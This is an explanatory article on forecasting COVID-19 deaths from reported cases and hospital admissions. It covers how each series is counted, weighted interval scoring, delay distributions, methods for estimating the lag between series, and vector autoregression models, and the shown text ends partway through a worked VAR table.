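# Forecasting epidemic deaths from case counts and hospital admissions with multivariate time-series models

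## What are the three series, and how is a forecast of one of them scored?

Epidemic forecasting means using current data to estimate how many people an infectious disease will infect, send to hospital or kill over the next days or weeks. *Behind the Model*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists buying supplies, staffing wards and timing routine operations among its uses. The data are mostly time series, with one count per day or week. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many health authorities published three series together: reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The three tend to rise and fall in that order, so a forecaster can use this week's cases and admissions, as well as past deaths, to predict next month's deaths. A model that uses several series at once is called a multivariate time-series model.

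### What each series counts and misses

Reported cases are infections that a test has confirmed and a health authority has counted in a given day or week. In England, a case was a person with at least one positive result from a laboratory PCR test, a rapid lateral flow test or a LAMP test (Meakin, Abbott and colleagues, 2022, *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*). A negative PCR result within 72 hours cancelled a positive rapid test. Norway counted only a person's first positive test within a period of at least 60 days. The series omits infections that are never tested for or never reported, so it depends on how much testing is done as well as how many people are infected.

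Case counts can differ greatly from the actual course of an epidemic. *Estimating the trend of COVID-19 in Norway by combining multiple surveillance indicators* (Rø, Lyngstad and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Norwegian data sources from March 2020 to the end of 2023, some of which covered only part of that period. In early 2022, the testing rules changed in the middle of the Omicron wave, and confirmed cases began to fall at least a month before the other indicators did. Anyone looking only at case counts would have thought the wave was over while it was still growing.

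Hospital admissions are new patients who enter hospital with the disease in a given day or week. They depend less than case counts on testing habits in the community, because hospitals tested most emergency patients. Some admission counts include patients who were in hospital for other reasons. England counted any patient with a positive PCR result in the previous 14 days, including people who first tested positive on the ward, so a patient with a broken leg and a mild infection counted as a COVID-19 admission. Norway's main series included only patients for whom the clinician judged COVID-19 to be the main cause of admission, and a separate indicator tracked the others. When infection is common and mild, a count like England's includes many patients whom the virus is unlikely to kill, so it is less closely related to later deaths. Admissions also differ from the hospital census, which is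 the number of COVID-19 patients present on a given day, regardless of when they arrived.

Deaths are easier to observe than infections, but the count still depends on which deaths are attributed to COVID-19. Norway counts deaths for which the register gives COVID-19 as the underlying or a contributing cause. NHS England's daily hospital figures included patients who had tested positive and patients whose death certificate mentioned the disease, according to *Correcting delayed reporting of COVID‐19 using the generalized‐Dirichlet‐multinomial method*. *Excess death estimates compared with state-reported and observed COVID-19 deaths* reports that the United States had no standard definition for reporting until December 2021, so states could count differently before then. Where tests were scarce, many deaths went uncounted because, as *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*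 points out, reporting systems generally do not list COVID-19 as the cause without a positive test. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, also identify inconsistent certification as a problem.

One way to gauge the gap between actual and reported COVID-19 deaths is to divide excess deaths by reported COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected from past years. In early figures from *The World Mortality Dataset*, the ratio was 2.7 in Peru, 2.3 in Mexico, 1.2 in the United States and 0.6 in France. The French ratio probably fell below 1 because France also counted suspected COVID-19 deaths, and perhaps because influenza killed fewer people than usual.

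These ratios are a smaller problem for forecasting than they look. Reported and excess deaths rose and fell closely together from week to week even where the undercount was large, with a correlation of 0.89 in Peru. Nearly all the forecasts are of reported deaths, and a model that learns how reported deaths follow reported cases can still work if both are undercounted by a constant amount, but an undercount that changes from month to month makes its forecasts less accurate.

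### New or total, by event or by report

Each series can be reported as an incident count, which gives the new events in a period, or a cumulative count, which gives the total since the epidemic began. The main US forecasts calculated a week's incident deaths by subtracting last Saturday's cumulative deaths from this Saturday's. The result could be negative when a state removed "probable" COVID-19 deaths from its running total. Negative counts occurred 11 times in the period that *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* covers, and the evaluators did not score those weeks.

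A health authority can file a death under the day the person died (the event date) or the day the notice arrived (the report date). *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region* (Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2022) shows that deaths in England's first wave peaked on 9 April 2020, while reports of deaths peaked 13 days later, on 22 April. Counts by report date also dip on Sundays and Mondays, probably because some staff do not work at weekends. Counts by event date follow the course of the epidemic, but their latest days are always incomplete. On 29 June 2020 the English data showed 50 to 100 deaths a day for the week up to 25 June, then 12, 9 and 0 for the last three days. Those last figures were low because notices had yet to arrive, and they rose as the notices came in.

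The apparent lag between hospital admissions and deaths depends on which date is used to count deaths. *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) found that, in US data from April 2022 to March 2023, deaths trailed admissions by 8 days when counted by date of death and by 21 days when counted by date of report. The extra 13 days are mostly reporting delay, but they still give more warning to a forecaster who is predicting deaths by report date. A model fitted to one kind of count, however, will mistime its forecasts of the other.

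### Why one series can forecast another

A person who dies of COVID-19 has usually been infected, tested positive, and then been admitted to hospital. Each step takes time, and only some of the people at one step go on to the next. According to Meakin and colleagues, hospital admissions in theory depend on the number of recent cases, the share of cases that need and seek hospital care, and the delay before they arrive. Deaths similarly depend on the number of recent cases or admissions, the share that end in death, and the delay before death. If the share and the delay hold steady, many of the people who will die in the coming weeks are already counted among today's cases and patients.

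Infected people do not always go from a positive test to hospital admission to death in that order. Some die in care homes without entering hospital, and others test positive only after admission. The share of cases that lead to admission or death, and the delays between these events, also shift as testing, treatment and the virus change.

Forecasters call the series they want to predict the target series, and any other series that enters the forecast a predictor series. A univariate forecast uses the target's own past and nothing else. Writing $d_t$ for deaths in week $t$ and $h$ for the number of weeks ahead, it has the form

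$$\hat d_{t+h} = f(d_t,\ d_{t-1},\ d_{t-2},\ \dots)$$

A multivariate forecast adds past cases $c$ and past admissions $a$:

$$\hat d_{t+h} = f(d_t,\ d_{t-1},\ \dots,\ c_t,\ c_{t-1},\ \dots,\ a_t,\ a_{t-1},\ \dots)$$

Meakin and colleagues forecast admissions to English hospital groups with and without case counts. Their univariate model averaged standard methods for extrapolating a single series. They also built two models that used cases. One regressed admissions on local cases seven days earlier, and the other spread each day's cases over the following days according to how long patients took to reach hospital.

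### What a forecast contains

Most of the archived forecasts come from forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many independent teams in one format, publish them with a time stamp, combine them into an ensemble forecast, and score them all once the outcomes are known. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022, it had gathered more than 92 million predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

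A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. In the US hub, for forecasts submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020, "one week ahead" meant the deaths reported in the week ending Saturday 17 October, and "four weeks ahead" meant those reported in the week ending 7 November. A team that submitted on the Monday made its one-week-ahead forecast for a week that had already begun and had five days left. The hub accepted death forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead, but its own ensemble went only to four.

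The hub still runs in 2026, but its targets are now hospital admissions and the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19. CDC says it focuses on admissions partly because deaths are rare. National reporting of aggregate case and death counts ended in May 2023, so most of the evidence on forecasting deaths from all three series comes from the three years before that.

Hubs ask for forecasts as quantiles because a single number gives a hospital manager no idea how wrong it might be. The 0.9 quantile of a forecast is the number that the outcome should stay at or below with probability 0.9, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. For deaths, the US hub collected 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, which give a median and 11 prediction intervals. Each interval runs between two quantiles whose levels are equally far from 0.5. If the 0.1 quantile is 200 deaths and the 0.9 quantile is 420, then 200 to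 420 is the 80% prediction interval, with a 10% chance left over on each side.

Earlier influenza contests asked forecasters for a probability for each of a set of bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that sensible bins were hard to define for a new epidemic whose counts varied so much between places and months. Quantiles avoid this problem, but they don't specify how probability is spread beyond the outermost values, or whether a high count in the first week would make a high count in the second more likely.

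The simplest check on the intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside them. Over many weeks and places, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the outcomes. The forecaster was overconfident if they contain 60%, and underconfident if they contain 95%. But useless forecasts can also reach 80% coverage, since a forecaster could issue an interval from zero to a million in eight weeks out of ten and a very narrow one in the other two. And when a wave pushes deaths outside a model's interval in one state, it tends to do the same in several others that week, so 50 states amount to far fewer than 50 separate tests.

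Forecasts are also usually compared with a no-change baseline, whose median at every horizon $h$ is the latest observed value. The US hub took the spread around that median from past week-to-week changes. Meakin and colleagues used a normal distribution with standard deviation $\hat\sigma\sqrt{h}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of past changes from one observation to the next. Applied to weekly deaths, with 300 deaths in the latest week and $\hat\sigma = 50$, their formula gives an 80% interval of about 236 to 364 one week ahead and about 172 to 428 four weeks ahead. The baseline is close to the best possible forecast when deaths are level, but its median is too low every week when they are climbing.

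### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters have settled on the weighted interval score (WIS) for comparing forecasts. It accounts for both how far off a forecast was and how uncertain it was, and lower scores are better. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater signals, calls WIS the field's de facto standard.

The WIS starts from the score of a single interval. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper ends of a prediction interval, $y$ the outcome, and $\alpha$ the probability left outside, so that $\alpha = 0.2$ for an 80% interval. As Bracher and colleagues set it out, the interval score is

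$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

The first term is the width of the interval. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the second term is a penalty for an outcome below the interval (the forecast was too high) and the third a penalty for an outcome above it (the forecast was too low). The WIS combines the scores of $K$ intervals with the error of the median $m$:

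$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose a team forecasts a median of 300 deaths with an 80% interval of 200 to 420, and 450 people die. The interval is 220 wide and the outcome lies 30 above its upper end. With $2/\alpha = 10$, the interval score is 220 + 10 × 30 = 520. The median is off by 150. With this one interval, the WIS is (0.5 × 150 + 0.1 × 520) / 1.5, or about 84.7. Of that, 50 comes from the median's error, 14.7 from the width of the interval and 20 from the outcome falling above it.

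WIS is measured in deaths, which makes it easy to read. If the team had forecast only the number 300, its score would have been its absolute error of 150, so including an interval nearly halved the score. A narrower interval of 280 to 320 would have scored 139.3 with the actual 450 deaths. It would have scored better than the wider interval only if the number of deaths had been in or near that range. With 310 deaths, for example, it would have scored 6, compared with 18 for the wider interval.

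The weight $\alpha/2$ cancels the $2/\alpha$ in the penalties, so every death by which the outcome lies outside an interval adds exactly 1 to the sum, whatever the interval's level. Width adds more for central intervals than for outer ones. Each death of width adds 0.25 for a 50% interval but only 0.01 for a 98% interval.

The WIS is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they actually believe. The older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, is proper too, but it can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80 when the outcome is 190. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 slightly more probable. The second gets the better (lower) WIS, 88.9 against 105.3 in a later correction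 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), because its quantiles were generally nearer to the outcome. The WIS seems the right choice for planning hospital beds, where a nearer forecast is more useful. Bracher and colleagues concede that the logarithmic score may suit cases where one gross miss has very serious consequences.

### Relative WIS

The WIS is measured in deaths, so it grows with the epidemic. A 10% error adds far more to the score in California than in Vermont, and more in January 2021 than in a quiet June. The US evaluators left national forecasts out of their averages because the national scores would have dominated those of the states. For the same reason, raw averages are unfair when teams forecast different weeks. Suppose one team submits only in quiet weeks and averages a WIS of 10, while the baseline averages 8 in those weeks. Another team submits every week and averages 40,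 against 60 for the baseline. The first team has the lower average, even though it did worse than the baseline and the second team did better.

Relative WIS corrects for this by comparing models in pairs, each time only on the targets that both of them forecast. For models A and B the ratio is

$$\theta_{A,B} = \frac{\text{mean WIS of A}}{\text{mean WIS of B}}$$

Model A's relative WIS is the geometric mean of its ratios against the other models. Dividing this by the baseline's relative WIS sets the baseline at 1, so a value below 1 means less error than the baseline. If every model had forecast every target, the result would equal A's mean WIS divided by the baseline's. The US hub's ensemble scored 0.61 for deaths between April 2020 and October 2021, which means 39% less error than the no-change baseline.

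Relative WIS values are hard to compare between studies because a value of 1 means matching whichever baseline the evaluators chose. The US hub's baseline predicted no change, while *EpiFlow* used ARIMA, a standard univariate model that can follow a trend. A relative WIS of 0.9 is a better result against a strong baseline than against a weak one. Raw scores are also calculated differently. Meakin and colleagues computed theirs from two intervals, and the US hub used 11.

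## How long do deaths lag behind cases and admissions, and how is the lag measured?

Most estimates put COVID-19 deaths one to four weeks behind reported cases and one to three weeks behind hospital admissions, though published figures for the gap between cases and deaths range from zero to 40 days. The estimates differ partly because patients died at different speeds in different places and waves. Much of the rest of the variation comes from how researchers measured the lag.

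### From one lag to a delay distribution

Some people die within days of a positive test and others after many weeks. A delay distribution describes this spread by giving the probability $\pi_k$ that a fatal case ends in death $k$ weeks after it enters the case count. The probabilities add up to 1. The simplest assumption is the same delay for every death, which would make deaths trace the same curve as cases, only smaller and later.

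To work out the expected deaths in week $t$, a forecaster takes the cases of each earlier week, multiplies them by the share who will die (the severity rate) and by the probability of that delay, and adds up the results:

$$E[d_t] = \sum_{k} c_{t-k}\; p_{t-k}\; \pi_k$$

Here $c_{t-k}$ is the number of cases $k$ weeks earlier and $p_{t-k}$ is their severity rate. This weighted sum is called a convolution. The formula also works for admissions if the severity rate is the share of admitted patients who die and the delays run from admission to death.

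Suppose 1% of cases are fatal, and death comes after 1, 2, 3 or 4 weeks with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean delay is 2.3 weeks. There are 10,000 cases a week, except during a surge in weeks 5 to 7.

| Week | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 | 120 | 200 | 270 | 240 | 160 | 110 | 100 |

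Deaths in week 8 are 1% of (0.2 × 20,000 + 0.4 × 40,000 + 0.3 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 10,000), which is 1% of 27,000, or 270. Cases peak at four times their base level, and deaths peak two weeks later at 2.7 times theirs. The wave of deaths is flatter because the deaths among week 6's 40,000 cases are spread over four weeks. The delay doesn't change the total, so the 50,000 extra cases still lead to 500 extra deaths.

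A forecaster who used a single lag of two weeks would get this wave wrong even with the correct severity rate. They would forecast 400, 200 and 100 deaths for weeks 8, 9 and 10, while the table shows 270, 240 and 160. The forecasts would be much too high at the peak and too low afterwards.

A single lag also distorts estimates of severity. Dividing week 8's deaths by week 6's cases gives 0.68%, and dividing week 10's deaths by week 8's cases gives 1.6%. The disease would seem to have become more than twice as deadly in a fortnight, though the true rate was 1% throughout. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) derives the general formula for this error. When severity is constant, an estimate that uses a single lag $\ell$ equals the true rate multiplied by

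$$A_t = \frac{\sum_k c_{t-k}\,\pi_k}{c_{t-\ell}}$$

In week 8 of the example, $A_t$ is 27,000 / 40,000, or 0.675.

### Delays in patient records

The most direct way to find a delay distribution is to count the days between events in the records of individual patients. Ward and Johnsen (2021), in *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, did this with Public Health England data from 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2021. The records gave dates for first symptoms, admission and death. Infection dates were unknown, so Ward and Johnsen took the time from infection to symptoms from earlier research, with a mean of about 5.8 days. They sorted patients by the date of first symptoms or, for the delay from admission to death, by the date of admission. Their mean delays, in days, were:

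| Period | Infection to admission | Admission to death | Infection to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2020 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| June to August 2020 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 24.7 |
| September to November 2020 | 9.7 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| December 2020 to 20 January 2021, uncorrected | 8.9 | 9.3 | 17.4 |
| December 2020 to 20 January 2021, corrected | 9.7 | 12.4 | 22.7 |

Individual delays varied widely around these means. In the first period, the standard deviation of the time from infection to death was almost 12 days. The first two columns do not add up to the third because the samples differ, and many of the people admitted to hospital survived.

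The correction in the last row is for right truncation, which occurs when the data end before all the outcomes are known. If two people fell ill on 5 January and one died on 15 January and the other in February, the data include only the first death. Recent records therefore contain too large a share of quick deaths. Correcting for this raised the mean time from infection to death by more than five days and removed nearly all of the apparent drop that winter. The paper's abstract still gives 17.4 days as the low end of its range, so anyone who takes the figure from there will use too short a delay.

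Estimates from the start of an epidemic are especially likely to understate the lag. *Epidemiological analysis of the early 38 fatalities in Hubei, China* reports a median of 8.5 days from admission to death. All 38 patients died between 9 and 24 January 2020, too early in the epidemic to include many patients who would take a month to die.

The phase of the epidemic can distort measured delays even when no records are missing. *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases* (Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between forward and backward delays. Researchers measure forward delays by following people who tested positive in the same week until they die, and backward delays by looking up when people who died in the same week tested positive. Backward delays are too short when cases are rising, because recent infections outnumber older ones, and too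 long when cases are falling.

In the worked example, the mean forward delay is always 2.3 weeks, but the mean backward delay changes as the epidemic grows and shrinks. Of the 200 people who die in week 7, while deaths are climbing, 80 tested positive one week earlier, 80 two weeks earlier, 30 three weeks earlier and 10 four weeks earlier, so their mean delay is 1.85 weeks. For the people who die in week 10, after the surge, it is 2.75 weeks. Park and colleagues show that when cases grow steadily at rate $r$, the backward distribution is proportional to $e^{-rk}\pi_k$. If cases in the example doubled every week, the mean backward delay would be 1.8 weeks. The convolution needs forward delays, so a forecaster who uses delays from last week's deaths will predict deaths too early in a growing epidemic.

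Delays also depend on age. *Time-dependent risk of COVID-19 death* (Hayashi and Nishiura, 2022) estimated the time from diagnosis to death in Tokyo. Between February 2020 and December 2021, the mean was 15 to 18 days for people aged 80 or over, depending on the wave, and 21 to 36 days for people in their fifties. The average for a whole city can therefore lengthen just because the virus has moved from care homes to workplaces. In January and February 2022, when Omicron was dominant, the mean fell to about 10 days in every age group. The data end on 1 March 2022, soon after that wave's peak in infections, so truncation may explain some of the drop.

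Pressure on hospitals also seems to affect the lag. Osaka ran out of intensive care beds in spring 2021. From March to June that year, patients aged 80 or over in Osaka died six days sooner after diagnosis than those in Tokyo. Hayashi and Nishiura suggest that more people were dying at home or in care facilities, where they could not always get active treatment.

The time from first symptoms to admission also changed. *Ten months of temporal variation in the clinical journey of hospitalised patients* analysed about 128,000 patients who fell ill before they were admitted. Their median delay was five days. It fell from nine days for people who fell ill in the first week of March 2020 to three days for those who fell ill in the week beginning 5 April, then rose to six by late August. Patients who later died were generally admitted sooner after falling ill than survivors, so a delay measured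 on all admitted patients is a little too long for forecasting deaths.

Patient records often lack the dates that researchers need. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* examined 7,415 early UK deaths and found a date of first symptoms for only 316 (4.3%). If doctors recorded that date more often for some kinds of patients than for others, the estimated delay would not hold for everyone who died.

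### Estimating the lag from the counts alone

Many forecasters have no access to patient records and must estimate the lag from daily or weekly totals, usually by cross-correlation. They shift the case series one day or week at a time, calculate its correlation with deaths at each shift, and choose the shift $\ell$ that gives the highest correlation between $c_{t-\ell}$ and $d_t$. In the worked example, the estimate would be two weeks, although only 40% of the deaths come exactly two weeks after the case.

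Scobie and colleagues used this method to get their US lags of 8 and 21 days from admissions to deaths. They tried shifts of up to 35 days in either direction, in moving 12-week windows, and chose the shift with the highest average correlation across states. Admissions trailed cases by only one day, so between April 2022 and March 2023 case counts would have given a forecaster one day's warning of admissions and one day more warning of deaths than admissions gave. Scobie and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate the course of the illness from delays in reporting. If a health authority takes several days to report a positive test, the measured lag from cases to admissions and deaths shrinks by several days.

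Lags are longer when the later series counts patients present rather than new arrivals. In Catalonia, COVID-19 diagnoses in primary care led the number of patients in intensive care by about 17 days, according to *Acute respiratory infection rates in primary care anticipate ICU bed occupancy*. Patients can stay in intensive care for weeks, so the number present keeps rising after new admissions peak, until as many people leave as arrive. The highest correlation between the two series was only 0.52, even after the researchers filtered out weekend and holiday effects.

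Nojiri, Kawakami and colleagues (2023), in *Case fatality rate considering the lag time*, cross-correlated cases and deaths in Japan's first seven waves. The national lags were 14, 16, 18, 10, 18, 14 and 12 days. Regional lags ranged from 6 days in Hokkaido in the seventh wave to 29 days in Chubu in the sixth. Some of this variation is probably noise. In the third wave, the national lag was 18 days, but the regions around Tokyo and Osaka both had lags of 26 days, and the peak correlation in the Tokyo region was only 0.19, which is weak evidence for any particular lag.

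Other researchers regress deaths on lagged cases. Barone and Chakhunashvili (2022), in *Pandemetrics*, fitted the line

$$d_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_{t-\ell} + \varepsilon_t$$

for several values of $\ell$ and kept the one that explained the most variance. For the first wave they found lags of 7 days in Italy, 8 in the United States and 10 in Australia. With one predictor, the share of variance explained is just the square of the correlation, so this method and cross-correlation choose the same lag whenever deaths rise with cases.

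A regression can also include several lags at once. In the worked example, regressing deaths on cases in each of the previous four weeks would recover the coefficients 0.002, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001, which are the severity rate multiplied by the four delay probabilities. This rarely works with real data, because case counts are so similar from one week to the next that many different sets of coefficients fit almost equally well.

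### Why a high correlation can mislead

In *Predicting mortality for Covid-19 in the US using the delayed elasticity method*, Hierro, Garzón and colleagues (2020) estimated that US deaths lagged cases by only nine days. They regressed the logarithm of cumulative deaths on the logarithm of earlier cumulative cases, testing lags of one to ten days on data from 4 to 29 March 2020. They chose the lag with the smallest error over the next three days. The nine-day model had an $R^2$ of 0.98. In New York City, the best lag was seven days.

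That $R^2$ is very weak evidence for the lag. If cases double every week, deaths will soon do the same, and the two curves will rise in step however far the analyst shifts one of them. With the delays in the worked example, a lag of one week with a severity rate of 0.49% would fit perfectly, and so would a lag of three weeks with a rate of 1.95%. Only a change in the growth rate, such as a peak, can show which is right. US growth was slowing by late March, so the data contained some information about the lag, but Hierro and colleagues tested no lag longer than ten days and so could not have found one of two or three weeks.

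The model still forecast well at first, with an error on cumulative deaths of at most 5.5% between 1 and 11 April. A wrong lag has little effect on forecasts while growth is steady, because a wrong severity rate compensates for it. Cumulative deaths are also easier to predict than daily deaths, since most of the deaths counted have already happened.

Correlation can even make deaths appear to change before cases. *An Early Warning Approach to Monitor COVID-19 Activity with Multiple Digital Traces* (2020) compared periods of rising or falling counts in US states. When the researchers allowed large shifts between series, they sometimes matched a fall in one with a rise in another, and deaths could seem to start falling before cases did. Reported cases and deaths also both dip around weekends, so unsmoothed daily counts tend to match best at shifts of 7, 14 or 21 days. This may partly explain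 Italy's seven-day lag.

Some analysts measure the lag by comparing the dates of the two peaks instead of using correlation, but a peak is a single day and its date can be due to chance. In *Graphical Trajectory Comparison to Identify Errors in Data of COVID-19*, the gap between peaks ranged from 0 to 23 days across countries and Chinese cities. Huanggang had a gap of 12 days, but its peak was only six deaths, so one or two more deaths on another day could have changed the gap.

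### Methods that let the lag vary

All these methods give one lag for a whole period. James and Menzies (2021), in *Estimating a continuously varying offset between multivariate time series*, tracked how the lag changed across the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from February 2020 to May 2021. In one of their four methods, they took each state's share of national cases on a given day, then searched the next 50 days for the day when the states' shares of national deaths most closely matched those case shares. The lag was about 10 days in March 2020, 30 days around September, 10 to 20 days towards the end of the year and about 40 days in early 2021.

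Their other methods gave the same pattern but sometimes different lags. When they estimated the lag for each state separately and averaged the results, it rose from about 5 days to 10, fell almost to zero and then climbed above 30. For this calculation they used a measure that is highest when deaths are proportional to cases. They rejected ordinary correlation because it can also be perfect when deaths equal a multiple of cases plus a constant, which would imply deaths even with no cases.

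James and Menzies suggest that the lag was short at first because few people could get tests and treatment was poor. They think that crowded hospitals may have shortened it again in late 2020, and that vaccines lengthened it in 2021. Four methods agree on this pattern, so it may well be real, but 40 days seems too long to be the time people took to die. In the UK records, the mean was never above 25 days, even counting from infection. Slow reporting of US deaths could explain some of the difference. The method may explain more, because the states' shares of deaths match their earlier shares of cases only if the same proportion of cases dies in every state. If vaccines reached older people faster in some states than in others, the best match could give the wrong lag.

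Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023), in *Time warping between main epidemic time series in epidemiological surveillance*, estimate a changing lag and a changing ratio together. Their method is meant for any two of cases, admissions, intensive care numbers and deaths. If $f$ is the earlier series and $g$ the later one, they look for a lag $s(t)$ and a ratio $r(t)$ such that

$$r(t)\,f(t) \approx g\big(t+s(t)\big)$$

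This simplifies the convolution by replacing the delay distribution with its mean, and so assumes the same delay for everyone who dies on a given day. The mean can drift over time.

One equation with two unknown curves has infinitely many solutions. For example, the lag could be zero every day, and the ratio could account for all the differences between the series. Morel and colleagues therefore choose curves that fit well without changing much from day to day. In a test on artificial data, they recovered the true lag and ratio closely. The test was easy, though, because they had generated the data from the same equation, with a single lag for each day and no spread of delays. Even so, the lag was hard to estimate where counts were low or flat, and the estimates were most reliable at the peaks.

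In the UK, the estimated lag from cases to deaths was negative at the start of the pandemic and never rose above about 18 days. Morel and colleagues attribute the difference between this and Ward and Johnsen's highest mean, 24.7 days, to the time between first symptoms and the reporting of a case. But Ward and Johnsen counted from infection, and subtracting their 5.8 days from infection to symptoms leaves about 19 days, which is close to the UK maximum. For France, Morel and colleagues also found that the lag from cases to admissions plus the lag from admissions to deaths roughly equalled the lag from cases to deaths, except at the beginning of the epidemic, when case counts were poor.

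### Why the estimates disagree

The short lags of spring 2020 probably have more to do with testing than with how quickly people died. Barone and Chakhunashvili note that Italy registered positive tests only when patients reached hospital. Its seven-day lag from case to death was therefore close to a lag from admission to death, which averaged about 10 days in the UK at the time. The UK's negative lag was also due to testing, because deaths were growing faster than testing capacity and so the rise in deaths showed up before the rise in cases. Faster testing means cases are recorded earlier, which lengthens the lag even if patients die as quickly as before.

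Slow reporting of deaths lengthens the lag, and slow reporting of cases shortens it. The lag also depends on the age of the people infected, the state of the hospitals and the phase of the epidemic. A lag from another country, or even from the same country a year earlier, is therefore a poor guide unless both sets of counts were made in the same way.

A forecaster predicts reported deaths from reported cases, so the lag between those two series matters more than the lag from illness to death in individual patients. Patient records can show whether an estimate is plausible, but a change in testing or reporting can shift the lag between the reported series by a week without changing those records. The forecaster then has to re-estimate the lag from recent counts, which contain little information about it until the epidemic's growth rate changes.

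## How does a vector autoregression forecast deaths from cases and admissions?

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several time series together, using one linear equation for each series with recent values of all the series as predictors. The economist Christopher Sims proposed the method in 1980, and it is still more common in economics than in epidemiology. A convolution requires the forecaster to supply a severity rate and a delay distribution, but a VAR instead estimates from past counts how closely deaths have followed cases and admissions. It also forecasts cases and admissions, which longer-range death forecasts need because some of the people who will die are not yet in the counts.

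### The three equations

Let $c_t$, $a_t$ and $d_t$ be cases, admissions and deaths in week $t$. A VAR with $p$ lags is

$$c_t = \mu_c + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\phi^{cc}_i c_{t-i} + \phi^{ca}_i a_{t-i} + \phi^{cd}_i d_{t-i}\right) + \varepsilon^c_t$$

$$a_t = \mu_a + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\phi^{ac}_i c_{t-i} + \phi^{aa}_i a_{t-i} + \phi^{ad}_i d_{t-i}\right) + \varepsilon^a_t$$

$$d_t = \mu_d + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\phi^{dc}_i c_{t-i} + \phi^{da}_i a_{t-i} + \phi^{dd}_i d_{t-i}\right) + \varepsilon^d_t$$

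The $\mu$ terms are intercepts, the $\phi$ terms are coefficients, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are random errors. For example, $\phi^{da}_2$ is the effect of admissions two weeks ago on this week's deaths, holding the other predictors fixed.

Each equation has $1 + 3p$ coefficients, so the whole model has $3 + 9p$. That makes 12 with one lag, 39 with four and 66 with seven. The total grows with the square of the number of series, which becomes a problem when a forecaster adds places as well as indicators. In *High-resolution Spatio-temporal Model*, Zhu, Bukharin and colleagues (2020) wanted to forecast weekly cases and deaths in 3,144 counties. A full VAR with two lags would have had more than 79 million coefficients to estimate from only about 308,000 counts. They reduced this to fewer than 80,000 coefficients by linking only neighbouring counties and ten big-city hubs.

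Zhu and colleagues also let past cases affect deaths but did not let past deaths affect cases. Applied to all three series, the same idea gives a chain from cases to admissions to deaths:

$$c_t = \mu_c + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi^{cc}_i c_{t-i} + \varepsilon^c_t$$

$$a_t = \mu_a + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\phi^{ac}_i c_{t-i} + \phi^{aa}_i a_{t-i}\right) + \varepsilon^a_t$$

$$d_t = \mu_d + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\left(\phi^{da}_i a_{t-i} + \phi^{dd}_i d_{t-i}\right) + \varepsilon^d_t$$

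This restricted VAR has $3 + 5p$ coefficients, or 23 instead of 39 with four lags. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, used the first two links of the chain to forecast admissions, reasoning that people are generally infected before they go to hospital.

Without such restrictions, a VAR can produce odd coefficients. *Short-term forecast of U.S. COVID mortality using excess deaths and vector autoregression* fitted an unrestricted VAR to weekly counts from Minnesota. In that model, each extra death in one week was associated with 27 fewer cases in the next, other things being equal. Deaths cannot prevent infections on that scale. The coefficient probably reflects the stage of the wave, since deaths tend to be high late on, when cases are already falling.

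Past deaths may help to forecast cases if high deaths are a sign that a wave is ending, or if people take more care when they hear of many deaths, and this is an argument against the restriction. The chain also ignores people who die without entering hospital. A forecaster can allow for these deaths by putting cases back into the deaths equation, which adds $p$ coefficients.

### A forecast four weeks ahead

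Suppose the three series are percentage deviations from trend, so that the intercepts drop out, and that a restricted VAR with one lag has these coefficients:

$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1}, \qquad a_t = 0.5\,a_{t-1} + 0.4\,c_{t-1}, \qquad d_t = 0.5\,d_{t-1} + 0.4\,a_{t-1}$$

All three series are on trend until cases rise by one unit in week 0. To forecast week 1, the forecaster puts the week 0 values into the equations. They then put the results back into the same equations to forecast week 2, and so on.

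| Weeks after the rise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Admissions | 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.604 | 0.594 |
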